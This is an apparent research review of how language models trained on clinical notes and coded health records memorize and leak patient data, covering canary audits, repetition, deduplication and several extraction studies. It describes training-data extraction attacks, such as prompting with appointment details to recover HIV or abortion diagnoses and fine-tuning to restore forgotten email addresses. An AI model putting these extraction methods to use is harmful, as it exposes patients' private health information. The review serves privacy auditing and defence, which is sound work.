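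The learning rate complicates the advice further. In the OpenAI study *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) measured the learning rate's effect with canaries, made-up secrets that researchers plant in training data so that a model can know them only through memorization. They fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model to classify bank customers' questions, and added a fictitious customer name and a random four-digit code to 64 of the training examples. They then ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave each one. Their measure, exposure, is log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank of the true code). It is 13.29 when the true code ranks first and 1 when it ranks in the middle.

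Each canary appeared eight times, all within the first, middle or last fifth of training. With a constant learning rate, median exposure was 3.68 for early placement, 8.74 for middle and 13.29 for late. The typical early canary ranked about 780th, and the typical late one ranked first. With a learning rate that declined along a cosine curve, the order reversed, and median exposure was 8.76 for early placement and 1.32 for late. By the end of that schedule, each step changes the parameters so little that eight appearances produce very little memorization.

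The learning rate in the Hubble runs also followed a cosine curve, yet the model still memorized late text more strongly. One likely reason is that the rate never fell below a tenth of its peak. Another is that text from the first quarter of a 100-billion-token run had far more time to be forgotten than text from the start of a 313-step fine-tuning run. In continued pretraining, placing notes early or late could therefore help or hurt depending on the schedule, and a developer would need to test placement with their own schedule.

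Spacing has a similarly mixed effect. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a model that reads screenshots on codes that each appeared only twice. When the second appearance came at about the same point in training, a gap of 125 steps led to more memorization than a gap of 16. This may be because the first appearance came earlier, when the learning rate was higher. It may also be that the model still has a low loss on a passage it saw recently, so a second pass changes little. Zuo and colleagues give a similar reason for spacing out passes over useful data. They found that once passes were 4 billion tokens apart, repeated text lowered validation loss as quickly as new text. Spacing passes to make each one more useful could also increase memorization, at least over gaps too short for the model to forget. Over the much longer gaps in Hubble, forgetting had the larger effect.

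### Whether forgotten text can come back

Early placement protects patients only if the model has really lost the text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, tested a case in which the text remained. They took small models that had learned pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of a failed energy company's mail, and trained them on Wikipedia text until the models could recall fewer of the pairs. GPT-2 Medium, one of these models, could still give 42 of 100 target addresses when prompted directly.

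The attack needs no real addresses. The researchers prompted the model for addresses, kept the 50 answers it gave the highest probability, and fine-tuned it on them. The number of targets recovered rose from 42 to 63 out of 100. The researchers then applied the same parameter changes to a matched model that had never trained on the targets. It got 13 right both before and after, so the attack depended on the first model's earlier training on the targets. Across six models of 0.1 to 4 billion parameters, the gain was 6 to 21 percentage points. The method also worked when none of the 50 answers concerned a person in the original data.

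The Hubble timing tests prompted the final models or measured their loss, but did not try to restore lost text by further training. Failure on those tests therefore does not establish that the text is gone, which weakens the case for relying on early placement.

The attack has limits that matter for medical records, though. Email addresses are often based on names, and recovery dropped sharply when Li, Chen and colleagues paired names with random strings. A birth date or diagnosis isn't based on a name, so it is probably harder to recover. The attacker also needs to know the format of the data, see token probabilities and fine-tune the model. When the team replaced the questions about particular people with a generic one, the gain disappeared. They warn that routine customization could make private data recoverable again, but their experiments do not show that ordinary fine-tuning on an unrelated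 task would do so. After deliberate unlearning, which trains a model to suppress specific data, the attack recovered almost nothing extra.

Fine-tuning also appears to make older data harder to extract. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, fine-tuned StarCoder2, a family of programming models, on 20,000 Java files. Before fine-tuning, the 15-billion-parameter version could complete 45.5% of a set of duplicated passages from its pretraining data. After one epoch it could complete 14.5%, and further epochs changed this little. The team did not try to restore the lost passages, so some may still be recoverable.

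### Larger models need fewer copies

In the table above, the 8-billion-parameter model was about as easy to attack on biographies at 16 copies as the smaller model was at 64. Carlini and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of extractable passages in their test set by 19 percentage points. In its review of earlier work, *FictionalQA* (2025) also reports that larger models memorize more and do so after fewer repetitions.

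Besides a model's size, its depth and the type of passage also affect memorization. Wei and colleagues trained three models with about the same number of parameters but 8, 16 or 32 layers, and the deeper ones memorized slightly more. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) examines how structurally complex a passage is in a model's internal representation. At moderate numbers of copies, larger models were less likely to memorize complex passages than simple ones, while small models tended to memorize the complex ones. The study counted only exact duplicates and verbatim output.

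Salerno and colleagues conclude from their code experiments that smaller models are more vulnerable to extraction of fine-tuning data, but their results support this only for samples with more than three copies in the corpus. On those samples, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 36.8 percentage points over its score before fine-tuning, and the 15-billion-parameter model gained 30.9. On samples with one, two or three copies, the largest model gained more. With two copies, for example, it gained 27.7 points and the smallest gained 17.2. Most notes in a hospital's corpus would have few exact copies, so the results for one to three copies are more relevant there. A leakage test on a small pilot model would therefore probably understate the risk in the full-sized one.

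### Repetition in fine-tuning

Salerno and colleagues fine-tuned for only three epochs, and validation loss did not rise. The 3-billion-parameter model could still reproduce 4.9% of samples that occurred once in the corpus, 23.7% of those that occurred twice and 45.1% of those that occurred three times. After subtracting what the model could already produce before fine-tuning, the gains were 2.5, 17.2 and 32.9 percentage points. Over three epochs, the model trained on these samples 3, 6 and 9 times respectively, so tripling the repetitions increased the gain about thirteenfold.

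Part of this steep rise comes from the kind of text that gets copied. Among samples with three copies, the largest model reproduced 69% of license notices but only 39% of program logic. License notices are templated text, so reproducing one reveals little. But the samples also included names and email addresses, and the researchers found many that the models had memorized.

In *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained for much longer, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B for 100 epochs on 9,723 medical question-and-answer pairs. They prompted the model with the first 100 characters of each example and counted how many words it then reproduced in a row. By the tenth epoch, the longest match was already more than 10 words, although the training loss was still above 1.0. At epoch 100 it was 16 words, which is below the usual 50-token threshold and shows that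 many passes do not always produce long verbatim copies. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and a low learning rate, so other settings could lead to more memorization.

The same experiments show that memorization is faster with a small corpus. Within 100 training steps, the longest match reached 70 words with 256 of the examples but stayed below 20 with 1,024. The training settings imply that each step covered 64 examples, so 100 steps amount to about 25 passes over the smaller set and 6 over the larger. Repetition therefore probably explains much of the difference.

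Averages hide these cases. Li, Huang and colleagues calculate that a tester who sampled 455 of the 9,723 examples would be more likely to find a longest match of 8 words than the true maximum of 16. A hospital that tests a few hundred notes for leakage could miss the patients who are most exposed.

The other examples in a training set also affect how well a model memorizes a given one. Li, Huang and colleagues found much longer matches, of more than 50 words, in a set of mostly general instructions with 200 medical examples mixed in. This may only mean that the general text was easier to memorize, but some of the 200 medical examples also had clearly different match lengths in the two sets. The canary experiments give cleaner evidence. In the screenshot model, the median exposure of codes that appeared once rose from 4.11 to 6.99 when Schwarzschild and colleagues added other codes that appeared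 8 and 16 times. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no interference between their book passages, biographies and test questions.

One explanation is that the canaries share a format. A model that trains repeatedly on some codes may learn the general task of linking a record to its code, and then link the rare codes more easily. Clinical notes also share a format, so training on notes that clinicians have copied forward many times might make a patient's single note easier to memorize. These studies did not test this on clinical text.

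Repetition also matters less when the model can find the answer in its prompt. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained some models on examples in which the customer's message contained the code that the response had to repeat. After 64 appearances, median exposure was below 1.2, close to chance. When the message did not reveal the code, exposure reached its maximum by 16 appearances. The first group had learned to copy the code instead of storing it. By analogy, the second mention of lithium in Ms. Dallimore's note may add little memorization, because the model can copy the word from the first. The model can predict the first mention confidently only by remembering something about her.

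### Skill and leakage in the same experiment

A hospital choosing r would want to know how much medical skill each additional pass adds and how many more records it makes extractable. None of the studies named so far measures both on private text while varying the number of passes. The studies of how many passes are useful did not test extraction. Li, Huang and colleagues tracked memorization of medical answers over 100 epochs but not whether the model became better at medicine. Salerno and colleagues monitored validation loss alongside extraction, but on public code and for only three epochs.

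Schwarzschild and colleagues come closest, although their secrets were synthetic and each run made one pass over the bank questions. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on held-out questions from 56.1% to between 91.3% and 93.9% in all 129 models they kept. Median exposure in the same experiments ranged from near chance to the maximum. A developer who looked only at accuracy could not have told which of these models would reveal a customer's code.

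## What has been recovered from models trained on patient records

Several teams have tried to recover private information from models trained on medical records. Their results show what an attacker can obtain and how much the attacker must know first. The earliest tests recovered almost nothing, but a 2026 test recovered long passages and sensitive diagnoses using only the details on an appointment reminder. Few of the teams varied the number of passes over the training data, so their results cannot show how fast leakage grows with repetition.

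### Early tests on masked models

For *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model BERT on notes from MIMIC-III, a de-identified database of intensive-care records. The database contains no patient names, so the team gave each patient an invented one and tried to recover patients' conditions from their names.

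In one test, a model filled the blank in sentences such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with ___", and the possible conditions were ranked by how well they fitted. The AUROC for diagnosis codes was 0.614, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Ranking the conditions by how common they were, without using the model, scored 0.926. Adding the patient's name to every sentence of the training notes raised the model's score only to 0.616. Another model was trained only on sentences that paired a name with a condition. For conditions that fewer than 50 patients had, it scored 0.570, while ranking by frequency scored 0.794.

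Lehman and colleagues also generated 500,000 sentences from the model, with mixed results. Vakili and Dalianis (2021), in *Are Clinical BERT Models Privacy Preserving?*, suspected that the poor quality of these sentences might be hiding leakage, so they used better sampling methods on the same English-language model. The new sentences were more natural but leaked little more. Among those containing a patient's name, 24% to 26% mentioned a condition that a patient of that name had, and 28% to 29% mentioned one that the patient did not have. An attacker could not have told which conditions were correct. Many of the correct matches were also uninformative, because the condition was vague, such as "pain", or the name was an ambiguous word, such as "Max".

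These results are weak evidence about current models. BERT is a masked language model, which learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides of them. It has no natural way to continue a prompt, so extracting text from it is awkward. Fine-tuning can make extraction impossible because, as *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition* explains, developers who adapt such a model to a labelling task replace the layer that predicts words with one that can only output labels. A generative model is trained to predict the next token, so continuing a note from its opening words is the same task it was trained on. Size also matters, and the smaller BERT has about 110 million parameters, roughly one-eightieth as many as the model trained on the family-practice notes.

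The training text also gave BERT little to memorize. Only about 10% of the notes mentioned the patient's name, and preprocessing removed digits, so the model never saw a date of birth. The attackers also had little information to put in their prompts. When Ronaghi and colleagues prompted their much larger generative model with a name and a few public facts, it too recovered diagnoses at close to chance. The early null results therefore partly reflect weak prompts.

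### Verbatim text from medical models

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested generative models that other teams had adapted to medicine by continued pretraining. They prompted each model with the first 50 tokens of a training document, had it generate 500 more, and checked whether the output contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the original. They ran the same test on a general model from the same family without the medical training.

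| Medical model | Training text tested | Tokens in that text | Documents with a 30-token match | Same test on the general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Me-LLaMA 13B | MIMIC-III notes | 1.4 billion | 15.32% | 0.10% |
| Meditron 7B | Clinical guidelines | 117 million | 10.48% | 1.23% |
| Med-LLaMA3 8B | Clinical guidelines | 117 million | 11.33% | 5.77% |
| Meditron 7B | Abstracts of medical papers | 5.5 billion | 0.50% | 0.51% |
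| Meditron 7B | Full medical papers | 40.7 billion | 0.25% | 0.18% |

Meditron 7B reproduced guidelines about 40 times as often as full papers, and the guideline corpus is about 350 times smaller. This would be expected if training repeated the guidelines more often. But nobody can calculate the number of passes without each source's mixture weight, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition.

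The guidelines also contain a lot of boilerplate. The team read 400 of the 50-token guideline passages that Meditron had reproduced, and 192 were identical disclaimers, such as a statement from the medical wiki WikiDoc that it is an educational tool. A disclaimer that appears on thousands of pages is repeated thousands of times even in a single pass through the data, and reproducing it harms nobody. The guidelines are also public, which may explain why the general model behind Med-LLaMA3 already matched 5.77% of them.

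The MIMIC-III result matters most for patients. Me-LLaMA's rate was about 150 times that of the general model, and with 50-token matches the rates were 5.41% for Me-LLaMA and 0.02% for the general model. However, Me-LLaMA was larger, with 13 billion parameters to the general model's 7 billion, and, more importantly, the general model had never learned what notes from this hospital look like. A model that had learned the hospital's standard phrases could produce 30 matching tokens for a patient it never trained on. Testing Me-LLaMA on held-out notes from the same hospital would show how much of the 15.32% is templated text, just as Cooper and colleagues used newer Wikipedia passages to measure predictability.

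Exact matching also misses some copying. Li, Qian and colleagues found up to twice as many potentially memorized documents with measures that tolerate rewording. In the guideline tests, Meditron 7B exactly matched 10.48% of all documents, and 8.38% of them matched within the first 100 tokens of output. Longer prompts raised the rate, and the larger Meditron 70B matched 21.78% of the guidelines.

Further training did not remove most of this text. After the team fine-tuned Meditron 7B on medical exam questions, its rate of 50-token matches on the guidelines fell only from 8.85% to 7.90%. With 500-token prompts, both versions reproduced 87% of the passages that either one did. Fine-tuning hid most of the duplicated code in the tests by Salerno and colleagues, but a hospital cannot assume it will hide what a model memorized earlier.

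### Better diagnoses and leaked details at Yale

In a separate experiment, Li, Qian and colleagues measured both medical skill and leakage on private records. They fine-tuned models on 10,000 records of patients admitted through the emergency department of the Yale New Haven Health System. Each example gave the history of present illness, its date and the laboratory results, and the model had to list the diagnoses.

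Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's first diagnosis from 48.6% to 54.8%. The best fine-tuned results were about 11 percentage points above the starting model in cardiology and about 13 in nephrology.

Fine-tuning also increased leakage. When the team prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of a training record, the rate of 30-token matches rose from zero before fine-tuning to 2.29% after it. With 500-token prompts, it rose from 7.24% to 28.17%. The model produced the initial 7.24% without having trained on the records, perhaps by repeating phrases from the prompt. The other 21 percentage points came from fine-tuning, although some of those matches may be templated text. The team had stopped training once validation loss failed to improve for two epochs, but this common precaution did not prevent copying.

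The team then used software to detect protected health information in the model's outputs for all 10,000 training records and checked each detection against the patient's record. The team confirmed 3,192 instances, or about one for every three records. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations.

The 3,192 instances are private details that appeared in the outputs, and an unknown share of them came from memory. The team gives no matching count for the model before fine-tuning, and an age can be guessed by luck or copied from the prompt. The names may include doctors as well as patients, since the team's example is the physician who signed a report.

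The team also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with their source records and found 128 pieces of sensitive information that the detector had not flagged. Thirty were PHI, though 23 of those were only the patient's sex. The other 98 fell outside the usual definition of PHI and included 19 mentions of substance use or similar histories and 34 details about relatives. Because the team chose outputs that resembled the originals, these figures do not give a rate for all patients.

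The Yale experiment found that diagnostic skill and leakage both increased, but it covered only one way of training. It does not show whether fewer passes over the data would have kept most of the gain with less leakage.

### What an appointment reminder reveals

Li, Qian and colleagues prompted models with text from the records. Ronaghi and colleagues instead tested what different people could recover using what they might plausibly know about a patient. They defined six levels of knowledge, from public facts to a leaked fragment of a note. At each level, they prompted the model with the known facts to write a clinical note. The model always chose the most probable next token, so each result took a single attempt.

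They then measured what share of each generated note consisted of passages of at least 30 consecutive tokens copied from that patient's training notes, and whether the note revealed one of six sensitive diagnoses in any wording. GPT-5 first judged whether a diagnosis was revealed, and a human reviewer corrected the verdicts that rested only on symptoms. The team removed facts from the prompts that would give away a diagnosis, or left out patients whose prompts contained them.

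| What the attacker knows | Mean AUROC, six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| The same facts and the patient's name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| The same facts, name and part of the medication list | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Appointment details: name, date of birth, visit date, doctor, practice | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
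| Appointment details and chief complaint | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Appointment details, chief complaint and history of present illness | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The jump comes with the appointment details, which open a note and which a billing clerk or a relative might know. Ms. Dallimore's notes would all open with her name and birth date, so each training pass would strengthen the link between those details and her history.

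Copying also increased as prompts included more information. On average, 4.8% of each generated note was copied from the patient's training notes when the prompt contained only public facts, and 85.6% when it contained the most information. When the prompt contained only the appointment details, 95.9% of the generated notes included at least one copied run of text. Those notes drew on an average of 2.81 different notes from the patient's history. Someone who knows about one visit can therefore recover text from notes on other visits.

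To distinguish memory from good guesses, the team tested 400 patients for each diagnosis, half of them in the training data and half matched patients outside it. About half of each group had the diagnosis. Given public facts, the model did equally well on both groups, so its slight success came from general patterns. Given appointment details, its average AUROC was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data, with gaps of 0.32 for HIV and 0.29 for abortion. That leaves an AUROC of about 0.50 for HIV, which is chance, and about 0.62 for abortion among patients outside the training data.

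The AUROC covers only generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, either to confirm it or to rule it out. With appointment details, the notes mentioned HIV for 62 of 200 training patients and abortion for 76 of 200. The published HIV figures correspond to 49 patients who had HIV and 13 who did not. The model attributed HIV to 31 of the 49 and to none of the 13. For the other 18 patients with HIV, it wrote a note that ruled the infection out. The abortion figures correspond to the model attributing an abortion to 59 patients, correctly for 58 of them. In this test, a positive statement from the model was therefore strong evidence, while a denial was weak evidence.

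Common diagnoses leaked less. For depression, the AUROC with appointment details was 0.58, which is not reliably different from chance, and for anxiety it was 0.67. One possible reason is that the practices' template for a normal psychiatric review includes a line that rules out both anxiety and depression. A model that copies this line rules out both conditions whether or not the patient has them.

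### How much of the copied text is sensitive

A high copying rate overstates the harm if much of the copied text is templated. Ronaghi and colleagues sorted the copied tokens using rules that recognize section headings, standard denials of symptoms and similar phrases. They also counted how many patients' notes in the whole training corpus contained each copied passage.

When the prompt was appointment details, 36% of the copied tokens were templated, compared with about 87.5% in the review of systems. Of the copied passages, 45% appeared in more than one patient's notes, and 4.9% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. The history of present illness and the past medical history, which would contain Ms. Dallimore's fall and her lithium, were mostly specific to the patient and clinically revealing.

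Copying between visits probably made the sensitive text easier to memorize. Of the copied passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes.

### How far the family-practice results apply elsewhere

The test population differed from ordinary patients, which affects how far an attacker can trust a positive result. The team trained only on people with at least one of the six diagnoses and tested groups in which about half had the diagnosis in question. The model attributed HIV to none of the roughly 100 training patients without it, but a sample of that size cannot rule out a false-positive rate of 3%. In the full training set, 0.9% of patients had HIV. Among 1,000 such patients, about 9 would have HIV and the model would correctly identify about 3. At a 3% false-positive rate, it would also wrongly attribute HIV to about 30 others,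 so most of its positive statements would be false, though the true rate could be much lower.

The notes also identified patients by name and birth date, which the attack used to retrieve each patient's record. De-identifying the notes before training would probably make this attack harder, but it would not remove every revealing detail.

Overfitting may also have raised the leakage. Validation loss rose from 0.409 after the first epoch to 0.420 after the second and 0.447 after the third, while training loss fell from 0.192 to 0.112. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have meant keeping the model from the first epoch. By the end of training, the model gave the typical next token a probability of about 0.89 in the training notes and 0.64 in the notes of held-out patients.

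Finally, the team tested the model after continued pretraining but before any chat training. Chat training might make the model less likely to continue a note word for word, but the team warns that it might also make the model more willing to answer requests for patient information. Meditron retained memorized guidelines after fine-tuning, which suggests that much of the memorized text would survive chat training, although Meditron's fine-tuning used exam questions and did not train it to refuse anything.

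### Telling a memorized record from a good guess

A good medical model should predict that a patient taking lithium is likely to have bipolar disorder, so a correct prediction is not always a leak. Comparing predictions for patients in the training data with predictions for matched patients outside it is a realistic way to detect leaks, because it measures the disclosure of actual diagnoses. The comparison depends on how well the groups match, and it requires the developer to have kept some patients out of training.

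Canaries avoid the matching problem because they can't be predicted from the rest of a patient's record. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, use them in electronic health records (EHRs). Before training, they add a randomly chosen label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. Afterwards, they give the model the record without the label and compare the probabilities of A and B. The model can give the correct label a higher probability only by luck or because it has stored something about that patient.

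If π is the probability the model gives the assigned label, counting only A and B, the patient's score is

μ = 2π − 1

A score of 0 means no preference, +1 means certainty about the correct label and −1 means certainty about the wrong one. Suppose an auditor tests four invented patients from the training set:

| Patient | Assigned label | Probability of A | Probability of assigned label (π) | Score (μ) |
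|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Dallimore | A | 0.95 | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| Patient 2 | B | 0.48 | 0.52 | +0.04 |
| Patient 3 | A | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| Patient 4 | B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The model seems to have memorized Ms. Dallimore's label, but one high score is weak evidence because a model can be confident and wrong. The auditor counts the patients who score above some threshold and subtracts those who score equally far below zero. At a threshold of 0.5, one patient out of four is above +0.5 and none is below −0.5, so the excess is 25%. Four patients are too few to rule out luck, but with thousands of patients, lucky and unlucky guesses nearly cancel out and the excess reflects memorization. The auditor can then estimate how many patients' labels the model has memorized, but can't identify with certainty which ones.

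The researchers checked the method on a model they had deliberately overfitted to the records of 1,000 patients. The average score was 0.969 for these patients and −0.002 for 28,560 held-out patients. The model was often very confident about the held-out patients, but it favored the wrong label as often as the right one. When given enough of a training patient's earlier records, the same model could reproduce the later ones almost perfectly, but it did much worse on held-out patients. Without a control of this kind, a null result could simply mean that the test cannot detect memorization.

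Counting the extremes also catches memorization that an average can hide. Suppose a model has memorized the labels of 1% of its patients and guesses for the rest. The AUROC measures how often the model ranks a random pair of patients, one labelled A and one labelled B, in the right order. The model always does so if it has memorized either patient's label, which happens in about 2% of pairs. In the other 98%, it is right half the time. The AUROC is therefore about 0.51, which looks like chance, even though a model trained on 228,000 patients could have fully exposed 2,280 of them.

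To audit with canaries, the developer has to train a model with the canary labels in its data, so the results apply to that model and may not apply to the one a hospital would release. A recovered label shows only that the model has stored some patient-specific information, which may not include a diagnosis anyone could extract.

### Audits of models trained on coded records

Some medical models train on structured records instead of notes. These records list diagnoses, medications, procedures and test results as a sequence of codes, and the model learns to predict the next code. The records usually contain no names, addresses or free text, but a sequence of rare events can still identify a patient.

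*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) tested EHRMamba2, which was trained on MIMIC-IV, a newer de-identified hospital database. Given only demographic facts, the model predicted sensitive diagnoses little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.55 for infectious disease, 0.60 for mental health and 0.62 for substance abuse. Given the first 50 codes of a patient's record, it reached AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.75. A membership inference test on 10,000 patients found no significant difference between patients in the training data and patients outside it.

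The higher scores with 50 codes could reflect either memorization or medical inference. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is a reasonable inference. It also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its generated records for a 48-year-old with a history of falls, although the prompt gave no clear sign of it. To tell these apart, the team changed only the patient's age. They treat a prediction that disappears after a small change as a sign that the model has memorized the individual, and attribute one that holds for people of similar ages to a general pattern.

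This test needs no retraining and no held-out patients, but it can mislead. Disease risk depends on age, so changing a patient's age could change the prediction for good medical reasons. A model that identifies a patient from their codes might also make the same prediction after the age is changed. The test is useful for picking out cases for closer study, but it is weaker evidence than a matched comparison.

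Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough audit of a realistically trained model of this kind in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a 49.5-million-parameter model on the coded records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients, and a second model on the same records with A or B labels added. They tested for three kinds of leakage.

The first model was better at reconstructing 100 codes from the middle of a record when it had more of the preceding codes. This held for both training and held-out patients, and the gap between the two groups was at most 0.7 percentage points. The team also gave the model the shortest opening that distinguished each patient's record from the others and checked whether it went on to produce a diagnosis of depression. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, it did so in 16.4% of attempts for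 training patients with depression and 16.8% for held-out patients with depression. For patients without depression, the rates were 11.0% for training patients and 12.0% for held-out patients, so the test showed no sign that the model had memorized who had the diagnosis.

In the canary test, the AUROC for recovering the labels of training patients rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 at the best checkpoint, while for held-out patients it stayed at about 0.50. At that checkpoint, 30,529 training patients scored above +0.1 and 22,311 scored below −0.1, an excess of 3.6%. Only one patient scored above +0.5, and one scored below −0.5. This rules out the scenario in which 1% of patients are fully exposed, at least for the labels. The model retained weak information about many patients, and the test found no group that it remembered strongly.

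### Why notes leaked more than codes

The weak results for coded records are surprising, because training repeated those records far more often than the family-practice notes. The records came to 290 million tokens. If every training sequence filled the model's 2,048-token window, the training settings imply about 500 passes over them by the best checkpoint, compared with three passes over the notes. So repetition alone does not determine how much a model memorizes.

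Model size relative to the amount of training data probably explains much of the difference. The coded-record model had about 0.17 parameters per training token, and the family-practice model had about nine. The deliberately overfitted model had 49.5 million parameters, the same as the coded-record model, but trained on only 1,000 patients. That is roughly 40 parameters per token if those patients' records were of average length, and the model memorized their labels almost perfectly. Coded records are therefore not safe in themselves. A larger model trained on the same 228,508 patients might leak much more, and Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues list tests of larger models and smaller datasets as further work.

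The prompts also differed. A name, a birth date and a doctor together identify one patient, and training had repeatedly linked them to the text that follows. The shortest distinctive opening of a coded record, by contrast, might contain only a few common events in an unusual order. The test could also miss a diagnosis that came late in the record, because it generated at most 1,000 tokens after a short prompt. In about a third of the training patients with depression, the code first appeared after position 1,000.

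The choice of depression as the test diagnosis may also matter. The family-practice model barely leaked depression, even when prompted with appointment details, but leaked HIV and abortion much more. An audit of coded records that tested for HIV might give a different result, although rare diagnoses leave fewer patients to test.

The studies also differ in when they tested for leakage. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues report results at the lowest validation loss and later, but their model overfitted very little, and its canary scores were almost unchanged by the end of training. Ronaghi and colleagues tested after validation loss rose twice. No team trained models of the same size on both notes and codes from the same patients, a comparison that would show how much of the difference comes from the text itself.

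## Deduplication and why it conflicts with upsampling

Developers who train models on web text often deduplicate it first, partly because a smaller corpus costs less to train on. Clinical notes seem an obvious candidate for deduplication because clinicians copy so much of their text. But a developer who removes the copies from a scarce corpus usually then repeats the remaining text during training.

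### Finding repeated passages with a suffix array

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes two methods that many later developers have followed. One finds passages that recur word for word, even in documents that otherwise differ. It sorts the text because comparing every pair of passages would take far too long.

It first joins all the documents into one long sequence, then sorts every suffix of that sequence. A suffix is the text from one position to the end. The word "banana" has six suffixes, which in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Sorting places suffixes that begin with the same string next to each other. Here "ana" begins the second and third entries, so it occurs twice. A suffix array stores only the starting positions of the sorted suffixes, in this case 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3.

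A computer can build the array in time proportional to the length of the text, then scan it once, comparing each entry with the next. When two neighboring entries begin with the same 50 or more tokens, the method deletes the shared passage from one of the documents.

The 50-token threshold suits web pages better than clinical notes. The lithium sentence in Ms. Dallimore's notes is about a dozen tokens, and the history paragraph is about 40. Deduplication would not remove repeats of either unless the text around them also matched.

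### Finding near-identical documents with MinHash

Many web pages repeat a template in which only a few words change, such as an airline advertisement with different cities filled in. These changes break up the shared runs of text, so exact matching can miss the repetition. The other method compares whole documents.

It splits each document into all its overlapping runs of five tokens. The similarity of two documents is their Jaccard index, the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs that occur in either. If two documents contain 400 distinct runs between them and share 300, their index is 0.75.

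Calculating this for every pair would again take too long, so an algorithm called MinHash estimates it. A hash function turns each run into an arbitrary but fixed number, and the algorithm keeps the smallest number from each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard index. Doing this many times gives each document a signature of 9,000 numbers, in 450 groups of 20. Two documents become candidates if they agree on all 20 numbers in at least one group. For documents with a Jaccard index of s, the probability of this is

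1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance that two documents become candidates is 99.5% at a Jaccard index of 0.8, 30% at 0.7 and 1.6% at 0.6. The method then compares the candidates directly and treats two documents as duplicates if the number of token edits needed to turn one into the other is less than a fifth of the longer document's token count.

Whole-document matching is poorly suited to detecting copy-forward. If two equally long notes share half their text, their Jaccard index is only one third, and the method would almost never pair them.

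### Results on web text

Lee and colleagues applied both methods to C4, a cleaned crawl of 360 million web documents. Earlier filtering had left much repeated text, including a 61-word sentence about wedding designs that occurred more than 60,000 times. Whole-document matching flagged 3% of the documents as near-duplicates, and the suffix array flagged 7% of the tokens.

The team then trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original crawl and one on each deduplicated version. They generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt and counted the tokens that belonged to a 50-token run copied from the training data. After one epoch, these tokens made up 1.93% of the output for the original crawl, 0.19% after whole-document matching and 0.14% after exact matching. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted held-out text about as well as the original model,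 and sometimes better.

Deduplication did not remove the risk of memorization. When Lee and colleagues prompted the deduplicated models with the opening of a document, the models still reproduced the continuation more often if the document had copies in the original crawl than if it was unique. The researchers also warn that deduplication is not enough to protect medical records, which they say "should never be used in training data".

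### How much of a patient's record is copied

Clinical notes contain far more repeated text than the web. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined all 104 million notes that staff at the Penn Medicine health system wrote from 2015 to 2020. A word counted as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicated, and the share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. Slightly more than half of the duplicated text came from the same author's earlier writing, and the rest from colleagues' notes. The count missed reworded copies, so the true share is probably higher.

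Templates supply much of the remaining text. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) used software logs from a medical center in Oregon to trace how the text of outpatient notes was entered. In 2018, clinicians typed only 29.4% of the text and copied 14.7%, while templates supplied 55.9%. Copied text makes up a larger share of inpatient notes. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 23,630 inpatient notes in which 18% of the text was typed, 46% was copied and 36% came from templates.

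The measured rate of duplication depends heavily on the definition and the type of note. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* describes a study that found copying in only 9% of 167,076 Veterans Affairs progress notes, but the study counted only matches of at least 40 consecutive words. *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (2021) found that, within a single hospital database, one type of admission note was 97% to 98% redundant and one type of nursing report was only 0.12% redundant.

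Copying can also hide overfitting. If the developer splits the notes at random, a held-out note may contain paragraphs that also appear in the training notes, so the model can lower its validation loss by memorizing those paragraphs. Splitting by patient avoids most of this problem.

### How the mixture weight puts copies back

Suppose a clinician pastes a paragraph into five notes, and training makes 20 passes over the corpus. The model trains on the paragraph 5 × 20 = 100 times. If deduplication removes the four accidental copies, the model trains on it 20 times. Those 20 repetitions remain because the developer deliberately chose a mixture weight that makes training pass over the corpus 20 times.

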